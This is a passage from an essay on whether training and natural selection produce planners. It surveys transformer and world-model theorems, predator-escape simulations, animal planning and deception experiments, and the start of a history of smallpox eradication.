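Experiments on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, support part of this argument. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers trained on a few tasks behave as if they had memorised them, but shift to a general method as the tasks become more diverse. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two thresholds behind such shifts. One arises because memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the circuit for the general method forms in roughly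 the same time regardless of their number. This resembles the assumption that *f* does not depend on *N*. The other threshold probably arises because a network can store and retrieve only a limited number of separate tasks. However, the general methods in these experiments make predictions and need not involve any search among actions.

*When to Plan* (2026) describes a controller that learns to choose between a reactive policy and a planner. The controller planned less as the share of familiar tasks rose, and not at all when every task was familiar. Because the designers supplied the planner, this is evidence about when using a planner is useful, but little evidence about when training would produce one.

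### Short programs, small steps and limited time

Like variety, a bias towards short programs can favour search. Hubinger and colleagues describe an outer process that has to produce a route through one long maze. A route with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits to write down, and doubling the route doubles that. A program that can solve any maze stays the same length. If the outer process favours short programs, it may therefore produce a general maze solver even though training contained a single maze. The formula gives almost no reason to expect this when *N* is one.

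Gradient descent seems to favour simple solutions, and a network's limited size adds to this pressure. The genome, which specifies a brain only indirectly, may have a similar effect. This pressure favours a planner only when no simple rule does the job. For example, a walker can get out of any maze whose walls all connect by keeping one hand on the wall, which requires no search.

Selection and gradient descent may fail to produce a planner even when a planner would beat every alternative. Both proceed by small changes, so they can reach a planner only through gradual improvements, with at most small losses in performance along the way. Hubinger and colleagues call this *reachability*. They point out that search algorithms are complex, so a large part of one may have to be in place before any of it helps. For example, an animal would gain little from imagining the results of its actions if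 it could not compare them.

This could be a serious problem in the version of the model where planning takes 5,000 bits to set up. With 1,000 kinds of situation, fixed responses provide 10 bits for each kind and the best planner provides about 71. But an agent with one bit of search gets only 6, and the total does not rise above 10 again until the agent has about five bits of search. This is a valley in the adaptive landscape Dennett described, and a process that only climbs would stay at fixed responses, with no search. The formula leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that the outer process always reaches the best *x*.

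Selection might preserve the parts of a planner before they work together as one if they are useful for something else first. Hubinger and colleagues, writing in a different context, mention the possibility that a system that has to predict people must reason about how they pursue goals, and could reuse that machinery to pursue goals itself. Larger networks also make more algorithms available to training, so some path to a planner is more likely to exist.

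Planning also takes time. An outer process that penalises slow agents therefore favours working out rules of thumb in advance, so that the agent has less to compute. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest possible circuit for solving a problem, or the one with the fewest successive steps, can never be a searcher, though they label this speculative. Being able to store intermediate results favours planning, because an agent can then continue a calculation from one moment to the next. In *When to Plan*, one setting made each planning step take a tenth of an acting step, so a 15-step plan used up one and a half steps of acting time. As the experimenters made planning slower, the controller relied more on the reactive policy. In some unfamiliar situations the reactive policy chose poor actions but still earned more than planning, because it acted at once.

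### Hunted animals on a grid

An animal with a predator nearby can have very little time to think. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, propose that moving onto land gave animals more time. When vertebrates began to leave the water about 380 million years ago, the range at which they could see grew about a hundredfold, so an animal that once had a second to react could now have a hundred. Mugan and MacIver used computer simulations to find out where planning would help.

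Mugan and MacIver simulated prey that has to cross a grid of 15 by 15 cells to reach safety. The predator is one and a half times as fast on average. It pursues the prey aggressively three-quarters of the time and moves at random the rest. Before each step, a planning prey simulates its own possible moves and the predator's replies. Mugan and MacIver set the number of simulated states at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. Four directions give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, so even 5,000 states reach only about six moves ahead. Safety is at least 14 moves away, and there are about 268 million sequences of that length.

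The rival prey acts from habit. It starts with a set of complete routes on which the deepest planner survived, and it comes to prefer the ones that keep working. Once it sets off on a route, it never changes course, whatever the predator does.

In the open-water simulations, the prey's visual range varied from one to five cells. Seeing farther helped prey that simulated 1,000 or 5,000 states when planning, but made no reliable difference to the survival of those that simulated 100. Better eyes and better planning were therefore worth more together than apart, which could make it harder for selection to produce either. But planning was unnecessary in open water, since prey acting from habit survived about as often as the deepest planners at every visual range. Nearly all the successful routes followed the edge of the grid, much like keeping one hand on the wall of a maze.

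To simulate land, Mugan and MacIver scattered obstacles over the grid, making 20 layouts at each of ten densities. When obstacles were few or many, habit-driven prey again did about as well as planners. At middling densities, where open and closed areas formed clusters as they do in a savanna, planners survived significantly more often (p < 0.0001). They hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away from their route. In the layouts with the most varied escape routes, this behaviour largely disappeared when the prey could see no more than five cells, and the planners then did no better than habit-driven prey with long sight.

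Mugan and MacIver then matched their layouts to natural habitats by comparing the pattern of gaps between obstacles. The last column of this table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in survival at least as large as the one they found.

| Habitat the layouts resemble | Layouts | Survival: planning against habit | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal water with small patches of seagrass | 70 | No reliable difference | 0.07 |
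| Land | 139 | Planning better | Less than one in a billion |
| Coral reef, salt marsh, dense seagrass | 42 | No reliable difference | 0.3 |

These probabilities measure how reliable a gap is rather than its size. The land group also had the most layouts, which makes any gap there easier to detect, and the coastal result came close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The table is therefore much better evidence for a planning advantage on land than for the absence of one in water.

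The comparison gave habit one advantage, because it started with the planner's best routes, but it put fixed responses at a more important disadvantage. No prey in the simulation used a rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator", which selection might have built and which, like a reflex, responds to where the predator is now. The planners also had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, and their planning took no time or energy. The result therefore shows that planning beats memorised routes in patchy terrain, but leaves open how much it would beat a good reactive rule.

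Another of their simulations suggests that an animal can benefit from planning without doing it all the time. Some prey followed habit in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when they entered or crossed well-connected ones. These prey survived about as often as constant planners, with no statistically significant difference.

### From the simulation to the past

The simulation does not include inheritance, mutation or reproduction. It can show the conditions in which a planner, once present, would outlive its rivals, and this makes an advantage on land a coherent explanation for the evolution of planning. Establishing whether that advantage drove it requires evidence from anatomy, fossils and the behaviour of living species.

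The evidence from Mugan and MacIver's own comparisons is mixed. In fish, a neuron called the Mauthner cell triggers a very fast escape. It disappears from the vertebrate line after the amphibians, as one would expect if split-second reactions mattered less on land. However, many reptiles live on land and see well but show less evidence of planning. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also depend on overall brain size and on the faster neural computation of warm-blooded animals, since planning time grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. This is reasonable, but it means that living on land and seeing far were not enough by themselves.

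They also think planning probably did not begin with escape from predators. Early mammals may first have planned in calmer conditions, for example to find their way around a new territory where the dens and insect nests stayed put. After a while, they could follow the routes by habit. If so, selection could have built the machinery of planning for a slow problem and then adapted it to a fast one, which would ease the problem of reachability.

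### What competence requires

A planner needs a world model to make its predictions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at enough goals with several steps must have learned a world model, whatever its design and however it learned. An agent with only well-tuned reactions might still behave as if it understood its surroundings, but it could not be competent at that many goals.

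Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state *s* and action *a*, there is a fixed probability *P* that the next state will be *s′*. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state exactly, and it always acts in the same way given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Somebody who observes only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate every *P* with an error of at most

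√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and the agent can meet its goal in two ways: press a left-hand button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and have it open more than *k* times. The right-hand button is the better choice when *k* is 10, and the left-hand one is better when *k* is 50. A competent agent switches near 30, so we can estimate the probability from where it switches. This goal has a depth of 201, counting the button press and two subgoals for each push. The formula guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than 0.046 if the agent is perfect, and 0.065 if it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent.

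A second theorem covers agents whose goals all concern the next moment. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that acts perfectly whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. An agent can therefore pursue immediate goals perfectly without a world model.

They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that failure is limited. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell as the agent mastered deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

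The theorem guarantees a world model, which is less than a planner. Richens and colleagues state that the model exists in the agent's choices and that the agent may not use it to plan. Their proof needs only a limited set of bets, perhaps a few hundred thousand for the 20-state environment at this depth. A table of the right answers to those bets would count as containing a world model but would be useless for anything else. But a table could not cover goals in general. Twenty states and five actions make 100 pairs, and any set of these pairs can be a goal, which gives more than 10³⁰ goals with only one step. An agent that is competent across that range must generate its answers from something much shorter than a table, which makes it likely to be a planner.

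### Replies and extensions

Several papers from 2026 loosen the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that their failure rate is below one half. (At one half, an agent can choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, which reveals nothing.) However, after pressing the button, an agent can meet these goals by moving at random, because nothing penalises slowness. It can also achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals instead concerned what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. The paper therefore shows that knowledge of probabilities is hard to avoid, but an agent with this knowledge may do almost nothing that looks like planning.

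*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average failure. This is closer to how selection works, since a lineage can survive some failures if it does well enough overall. The paper also shows that competence under partial observation requires memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures, but only where the agent's tasks test the difference.

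*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that is not told which environment it is in. If two valleys have identical-looking forks, but water lies to the left in one and to the right in the other, an agent that does well in both must reach the fork with something different in memory in each valley. That difference alone does not amount to a world model. To recover one, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is enough to estimate the value of actions for a further set of test goals.

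Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that uniform competence is unrealistic. They prove that, for any failure rate below one, a suboptimal agent that responds only to the current state and goal will exceed that rate on some goal at some depth. This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, whose theorem assumes competence only up to depth *n* and allows agents to use their history, but it is a reason not to expect any real agent to model everything equally well. Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time and show that competence at goals built around that transition guarantees an accurate estimate of it. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that agents competent with only some of their possible actions have a partial world model that covers those actions.

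An agent with one goal needs to know much less than a full description of its environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for a single reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description can require 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent's best actions usually reveal the transition probabilities if its rewards depend on the next state, but can leave them undetermined if the rewards depend only on the current state and action (Batra, 2026, *From Optimal Actions to World Models*).

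Biologists have proposed that unpredictable food supplies or complicated social lives drove the evolution of advanced cognition. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation might have been enough. An animal that had to navigate correctly the first time, perhaps because failure would kill it, would need a world model that could also support imagination and reasoning about others.

The suggestion assumes that selection requires animals to be competent at many deep goals, which is what needs explaining. The theorem shows what an animal with that competence must know, but not why selection would require the competence of mice and not of ticks. Scarce food or scheming neighbours might be the reason. Death also fits badly into the theorem, because the proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and a dead animal cannot return to its earlier states.

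The same assumption, which Cifuentes keeps, as do Lu and colleagues, excludes any irreversible catastrophe. Rare events are a problem even when reversible. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at depth 201 allows an error about three times as large as the probability, so a very competent agent can still badly misjudge how likely the transition is. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn such transitions. An agent might still foresee an unprecedented event by chaining steps it knows well, as the hunter does when he breaks the branch before climbing, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

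## Do other animals plan or deceive in situations they have never met?

The prey in Mugan and MacIver's simulation planned because programmers had given them a planning algorithm. In living animals, behaviour that suits the future is weak evidence of planning on its own. A timer is enough to explain why a male mouse stops killing pups before his own are born. To show that an animal plans, researchers have to find behaviour that neither an inherited routine nor a history of rewards could have produced.

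### What would count as evidence

Many of the tests are based on an Estonian tale, which *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* retells. A girl dreams of pudding but has no spoon, so she later puts one under her pillow in case the dream returns. The psychologist Endel Tulving turned this into a "spoon test", which an animal passes if it collects a tool in one place for later use in another, with nothing around it to prompt the choice.

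A convincing test needs four things. The situation should be new, since an old solution might otherwise fit it. A delay should prevent the animal from just reacting to what is in front of it. The animal should act for a need it does not yet feel, because present hunger can make it interested in anything connected with food. (According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for such a need.) And past rewards should not favour the right choice over the wrong ones.

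These demands conflict with ordinary experimental practice. Statistical tests require many trials, but once an animal gets food at the end of its first trial, the problem is no longer new to it. If a raven passes 14 trials, it has solved a new problem only in the first.

### Tools and tokens worth keeping

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested great apes in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American, they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus and offered the ape one tool that worked and three objects that did not. The ape had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed whatever it left behind. When it could return an hour later, it could reach the treat only if it had taken the right tool with it and brought it back. Bonobos and orangutans did this more often than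 the baseline rate. They also did so after 14 hours, and when they could not see the apparatus while choosing.

Mulcahy and Call tested whether the apes had simply learned that carrying the tool brings food. They offered four other apes a reward for returning with the tool, without requiring them to use it. If carrying the tool were only a rewarded habit, these apes should have learned it too. But two of them never brought the tool back and the other two seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*.

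Ravens are a useful comparison because they do not habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so an inherited routine is unlikely to explain success at either task. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, taught hand-raised ravens that a certain stone opened a box of food and that a person would trade food for a certain token. Later, in a different place, each raven chose from a tray that held the stone or the token among useless objects. In some tests the tray also held a smaller treat that the raven could eat at once. Five ravens took part, four in each task at first. One dropped out of the later stone tests because she had invented a way to open the box without a stone.

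| Test, in the order run | Delay before use | Treat on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| Self-control | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Overnight | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Self-control, no wait | None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath rely most on the first trials. In all eight first trials across the two tasks, the ravens chose the right object, and in six they then used it. The three ravens that did both tasks could already have been rewarded for saving an object by their second task, but four of the five ravens succeeded in their first task, before they had experienced the delay or the consequences of a choice. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the choices were not habits. They also argue that the ravens took the length of the wait into account, because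 the birds always passed up the small treat when the better reward was close, but only about three-quarters of the time when it was 15 minutes away.

### What learning from rewards can explain

The biologist Johan Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments with animals that cannot imagine anything. Each one has two kinds of memory. The value *v* belongs to an action towards an object, such as picking up the token. The value *w* belongs to a situation, such as facing the person who trades. When an action leads from one situation to the next, both values move part of the way towards the worth of the new situation, which is its inborn value *u′* plus its learned value *w′*:

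change in *v* = α × (*u′* + *w′* − *v*)

change in *w* = α × (*u′* + *w′* − *w*)

Food has inborn value. Facing the trader acquires value because trading leads to food, and picking up the token then acquires value because it leads to facing the trader. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and it is why an animal trained with a clicker will work for the click alone.

We can estimate what such an animal would do on its very first test. In Lind's settings α is 0.2, good food is worth 6, every action starts with a value of 1, and the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. After 35 rewarded trades, which is how many the ravens had in training, picking up the token is worth about 5.98. After five fruitless encounters with a useless object, picking that up is worth 0.33. The chance of taking the token from a tray with three useless objects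 is then

*e*^5.98 / (*e*^5.98 + 3 × *e*^0.33) ≈ 0.99

The ravens took the token 143 times out of 144. For the stone, with the eight training trials that Lind allows, the same calculation gives 85%, close to the ravens' 89%. The calculation simplifies Lind's simulation by leaving out small costs and treating the four objects as direct competitors. It also depends on the settings, and if food were worth 3, the figure for the token would drop to 83%. The close match is therefore not impressive as a prediction, but the calculation does suggest that success on first trials isn't evidence of planning. Ravens choosing at random would have got all eight first trials right about once in 65,000 attempts, but an animal with no conception of the future would probably get most of them right, because training had already made the object attractive. Osvath and a colleague had conceded something similar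 in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), where they allowed that heavy training might explain why apes that saved tokens picked the right item.

Lind's model fits less well elsewhere. In the token version of the self-control test, the simulated ravens almost never took the small treat. The real ones took it in 15 of 56 trials, then again refused it every time once the wait was removed. Delay clearly affected the real ravens more than the simulated ones. This does not establish foresight, since a learning rule can let delay weaken the effect of a reward, and the test without a wait also came last, after many more rewarded trials. The model also predicted that the apes in Mulcahy and Call's control test would bring the tool more often than they did. Lind plausibly suggests that the long gap made the connection between tool and food hard to learn, but the simulation did not include this effect.

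Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) replied to other critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. Lind quotes their definition of flexible planning, which requires decisions about a future beyond the reach of the animal's senses, in a domain for which it has no predisposition. His simulated ravens meet that definition but do not plan, because they never compare the predicted results of different actions. So one can accept that the real ravens planned in Osvath and Kabadayi's sense and still doubt that they foresaw anything. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, holds that the raven experiment does not demonstrate planning at all.

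Lind overstates his case when he presents programs that beat people at chess and Go as proof of what associative learning can achieve. Those programs learn the values of positions from experience, but they also search ahead through possible moves before choosing one. Because they plan, their success is weak evidence of how far an animal could get by learned values alone.

### Storing breakfast

Lind's model does not cover birds that store food, which have inherited tendencies to hide things and several kinds of hunger. Nicola Clayton and three colleagues ran the best-known experiment on such birds, and *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) reports its main figures. Eight western scrub-jays spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and others in one where they got none. When the jays could store food in both compartments one evening, they put an average of 16.3 items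 in the one without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a further test, each compartment offered a different food in the morning, and the jays tended to store in each the food it would lack.

This is better evidence than the ravens' first trials, because the jays had never recovered stored food there during training, so they could not have learned the right choice from being rewarded for storing. But they might have learned it from hunger. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, built a simulated bird whose tendency to store food in a place grows slowly whenever it is hungry there. This bird stores more in the compartment where it has gone hungry, without thinking about the next morning. The model has a separate hunger for each kind of food, so the same rule can account for the second test, because a bird that has eaten its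 fill of peanuts in one compartment stays hungry for other food there.

Clayton worked on both studies, which makes the second more convincing, since she had an interest in the richer interpretation. Brea and colleagues applied the model to 28 published experiments, 11 of them on planning. About half of the simulated experiments reproduced the significance of the main result when they used as many birds as the real ones, and 85–90% did with ten times as many. A rival model that planned by replaying past events did no better. However, Brea and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each experiment, and with a single set of settings the models could not reproduce the large differences between experiments. The work shows that planning is unnecessary to explain each result, but it gives much less reason to think that one simple mechanism produced them all. *Revisiting episodic-like memory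 in scrub jays* (2025) also argues that association alone cannot explain how jays search for stored food.

Scrub-jays and Eurasian jays have done well in tests of planning for needs they do not yet feel. After eating one food until they no longer wanted it, they stored food according to what they would want later. The breakfast result is less secure, because Canada jays did not show the same behavior. Canada jays may differ from scrub-jays, or the original result may be less general than it seemed.

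### Setting the right tool against the best-rewarded one

An experiment can separate foresight from learned value most directly if each would lead the animal to choose a different object. A team that included Clayton and the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, a prominent sceptic, ran such an experiment with New Caledonian crows and registered its methods in advance. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), a review, describes the procedure. The crows first learned to use a stick, a hook and a stone, each with its own apparatus. They then practised a sequence in which they saw the stick apparatus with food in it, chose one of five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and returned with it ten minutes after that. The stick was always the correct choice during practice.

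In the test, the crows saw the hook apparatus or the stone apparatus instead. The stick had brought them the most food and was the only object that had ever worked in this sequence, so a crow guided by each object's total value should have taken it. But the crows chose according to the apparatus they had just seen. They must have remembered a particular recent event and let it override a strong habit.

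This is the strongest of the tool-choice results, but it may have a simpler explanation. The crows had learned which tool went with which apparatus, so remembering the hook apparatus could have made the hook attractive without any thought of going back. Even so, the crows had to combine familiar parts in a new way, which Cosmides and Tooby expect an improvising mind to be able to do. De Mahy and colleagues published an objection, and Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) defended the experiment in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*. New Caledonian crows use tools in the wild, so the result is weaker evidence of abilities outside a species' usual way of life than the raven experiments were meant to provide.

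### Planning outside the laboratory

Wild animals have no trainers, but observers usually know little about what the animals have learned or seen. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) analysed about 25 hours of video from cameras at termite nests in the Republic of Congo. At an underground nest, a chimpanzee needs a stout stick to make a tunnel and then a thin probe to fish the termites out. At a nest above ground, it needs only the probe, because it can clear a hole with a finger or a twig.

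Chimpanzees brought 190 of the 239 probes with them. They brought only 8 of the 42 stout sticks, which last for weeks and were usually already at the nest, and none of the 18 twigs, which grow everywhere. They never took a stout stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been useless. On seven occasions they arrived at an underground nest with the complete set of tools. Musgrave and colleagues infer that the chimpanzees had a particular type of nest in mind before they arrived.

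The pattern suggests that chimpanzees gather tools for a destination. But the cameras recorded little beyond the nest, so they rarely showed whether a chimpanzee had seen the nest before making its tool. Musgrave and colleagues classify the behaviour as, at a minimum, planning for a current need. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, raise a related doubt about chimpanzees that carry stones to nut trees. The animals may already want nuts when they set off, and may have learned that tools and nuts go together.

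Van Schaik and colleagues looked for planning in orangutans' travel rather than their tool use. Mature male orangutans in Sumatra give loud calls that carry for more than a kilometre, and they face in one direction while calling. The researchers compared that direction with where 15 males later went. If the two were unrelated, the angle between them would average 90 degrees. After an evening call near the nest, the typical angle the next day was between about 50 and 70 degrees, and it stayed below the chance average until late afternoon. Part of this could come from a male's tendency to keep heading the same way, but that would not explain why males announced changes of direction with new calls. The evidence is good that a male holds on to a direction overnight, but it does not show whether he chose it by comparing possible destinations.

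### Where the dispute stands

Sceptics point out that animals often fail to make preparations that foresight would make obvious. Musgrave and colleagues acknowledge that apes in one experiment made fewer than two tools on average, even though they could see that a future task would need at least eight. In *Instinct vs. Insight*, Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley describe two dolphins that had to drop four weights into a container to get a fish. When the weights lay scattered up to 20 feet away, the dolphins fetched them in separate trips instead of gathering all four. The ape result seems to be stronger evidence against foresight, because an extra swim of 20 feet takes a dolphin little effort and may not be worth planning to avoid.

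Researchers also disagree about whether chimpanzees can prepare for two futures that cannot both happen, as a person does by taking both sunglasses and an umbrella. Engelmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that chimpanzees prepare for alternative outcomes. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, answer that simpler explanations fit the behaviour. The dispute matters because a planner needs to distinguish alternatives to compare them. An animal that anticipates only one future could prepare for it but could not weigh it against another.

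Recordings from rats' brains provide some evidence that rats compare routes before choosing one. A rat at a fork in a maze often pauses and looks one way and then the other. Osvath and Johansson (2024) note in *A short natural history of mental time travels* that during these pauses, cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, represent the different routes. In other recordings, sequences of activity just before a run traced possible paths towards a remembered goal. This is closer to direct evidence of planning than any choice between tools, because the rat's brain represents the routes before the rat takes one. However, the rat is representing events only moments away, in a familiar maze. Osvath and Johansson use such findings to argue that human foresight grew gradually out of much older abilities, which would make it less useful than it sounds to ask whether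 foresight is unique to humans.

Researchers had not agreed on an answer by late 2026. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reported much disagreement over how to interpret planning experiments, and the introduction to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* still treated the basic question as open in November 2025. In the same month, Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, found growing evidence that several species can answer an unexpected question about an event they had no reason to memorise. This is relevant to planning because memories of particular events can be used to imagine others, but an animal could have such memories without ever using them this way. Corda and Zapata (2026) reviewed the object-choice tasks and proposed a narrower definition of future-oriented cognition, because very different mechanisms can produce anticipation.

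New observations continue to support the richer interpretation but don't settle the question. *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, published in September 2026, reports that some captive bonobos in semi-natural conditions were already carrying tools or suitable materials when they arrived at a new foraging device. In Mulcahy (2018), *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, a single orangutan spontaneously hung up a raking tool between uses, without training, and mostly when he could expect to need it again. Both sides now accept that animals often act in ways that serve their future needs, but they disagree about whether any animals do so by imagining the future. If apes and corvids (the crow family) both imagine the future, the ability probably arose more than once, since their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago.

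### Inherited tricks and tricks fitted to a rival

Foresight is also hard to tell from routine in cases of deception. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males from other species with the signal that those males' own females would give. When a male comes to mate, the *Photuris* female eats him. She doesn't need to understand that he has made a mistake, or even that he can make one. Males that flash to find mates appeared generation after generation, and selection favoured females whose replies attracted them. The entomologist James Lloyd found that a single female may have several replies, each suited to a different kind of prey, but each reply still lures a kind of male that her ancestors met many times.

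Scrub-jays seem to adjust their deception to what an individual rival knows. They steal one another's stored food, and in an experiment that Nathan Emery and Clayton published in 2001, jays that had been watched while hiding food later moved more of it to new places than jays that had hidden it in private. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* stresses that the watcher had gone by the time the jay moved its food, so the jay was not reacting to anything the watcher was doing. It also stresses that, among the watched jays, only those that had stolen food themselves took this precaution.

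Sceptics of animal mind-reading, such as Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, argue that most experiments cannot distinguish an animal that understands what others know from one that has learned how others behave. A jay might remember being watched at a certain spot and feel an urge to move the food, without thinking about what the other bird knows. But that explanation leaves out the role of the jay's own experience of stealing. A jay that has watched another bird hide food and then taken it appears to apply that experience when hiding its own. If so, it anticipates a future theft by a bird that is no longer there.

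In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016), Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner tested whether ravens guard food from a rival they cannot see. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into a neighbouring room. Later, each raven hid food while a loudspeaker in that room played the sounds of other ravens. The ravens guarded their food as they did when a real competitor could see them, but only if the peephole was open. No other bird was visible, so they could not have been responding to another raven's gaze. They had used the peephole only to watch others, so they had to take a small step of reasoning that past rewards had not taught them, and work out that another raven might watch them through it.

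The most elaborate case is Santino, a chimpanzee at a Swedish zoo who collected stones before the zoo opened and threw them at visitors later in the day. According to Faunalytics' *Do Animals Think About The Future?*, he did not store stones in the season when the zoo was closed. Visitors learned to back away when they saw him coming with a stone. Mathias Osvath and Elin Karvonen report in *Spontaneous innovation for future deception in a male chimpanzee* (2012) that he then placed heaps of hay near the visitors' area, hid stones under them, and held back the threatening display that usually came before a throw. When people came close, he could throw before they had time to retreat.

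Reward could explain why Santino kept hiding stones once it had worked, so the first concealment matters most. Osvath and Karvonen believe they saw it. On their account, he had never been rewarded for hiding a stone, and the visitors he meant to deceive were not there. If they are right, this is the clearest example of an animal arranging a situation it had never met. But the example rests on one animal and, because only the first concealment counts, on one occasion. An observer also could not be certain that the hay was there to hide the stones until Santino had used it that way.

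Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp compared deception across primate species in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). They collected field reports of primates deceiving one another and adjusted for how long observers had studied each species. Species with a larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, deceived more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. The correlation suggests that this kind of deception depends more on general brainpower than the firefly's does. But a larger neocortex might help an animal learn useful tricks faster without enabling it to foresee their effects. The reports also came from chance sightings, and observers may notice deception more readily in species they already think are clever.

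### New means to old ends

In most of the planning studies, animals responded flexibly to a familiar kind of situation. The apes and ravens saved objects that had already brought them food. The jays stored breakfast where they had gone hungry on earlier mornings, and the chimpanzees carried probes to the kind of nest where probes work. The details varied, but the animals had met every important relation before, so learned values or simple associations may be enough to explain what they did.

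A few results go further. The crows solved a sequence that had never before required a hook or a stone. Thieving jays protected food against a theft that had not occurred, and ravens that had only looked through the peephole themselves guarded their food as if another raven might be watching through it. If Osvath and Karvonen are right about the first heap of hay, Santino created a situation that no chimpanzee had ever profited from. The peephole experiment is the most persuasive because past rewards explain it least well. Santino's case would be the most impressive if it did not depend on a single animal.

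All of these animals were still pursuing familiar goals, whether to get food, keep it from thieves or drive off strangers. None of the studies shows an animal pursuing a one-off goal, one that nothing in its past had made worth wanting. Such a goal would also be hard to detect. Experimenters motivate animals with food because they know animals want it, and an animal with a one-off goal could not explain what it was trying to do.

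## How did humans come to pursue goals that exist only once?

Unlike other animals, people can explain their goals, and they often do so in writing. In May 1959 the World Health Assembly, where member states set the policy of the World Health Organization (WHO), voted unanimously to eradicate smallpox worldwide. Nobody had ever eradicated a human disease, and smallpox could disappear only once. The last naturally occurring case came about 18 years later.

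### A world without smallpox

*Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, distinguishes eradication, which stops transmission for good, from control, which keeps a disease rare and has to continue year after year. According to a 1958 World Health Assembly resolution, countries were spending more on controlling smallpox than it would cost to eradicate it, and they could stop vaccinating once it was gone. The plan adopted the next year rested on the predictions that smallpox would stop spreading in any country that successfully vaccinated 80% of its people within four or five years, and that if every infected country did this, none could reinfect the others.

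Most of the links in this chain came from experience. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister who proposed the programme, knew that compulsory vaccination had stopped transmission in the Soviet Union by 1936, but that the disease kept coming back across the border, causing 537 cases between 1950 and 1957. Campaigns against other diseases also offered lessons, some of them discouraging. From 1909 an American commission tried to eradicate hookworm, an intestinal parasite, and examined more than two million people within five years. The work spread to 52 countries before careful field studies found that infection rates had hardly fallen. A campaign against yellow fever had quick early successes in cities, but its planners had wrongly assumed that monkeys and other animals did not carry the disease.

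Planners could treat the many countries that had already eliminated smallpox as trials for eradicating it worldwide, which could happen only once.

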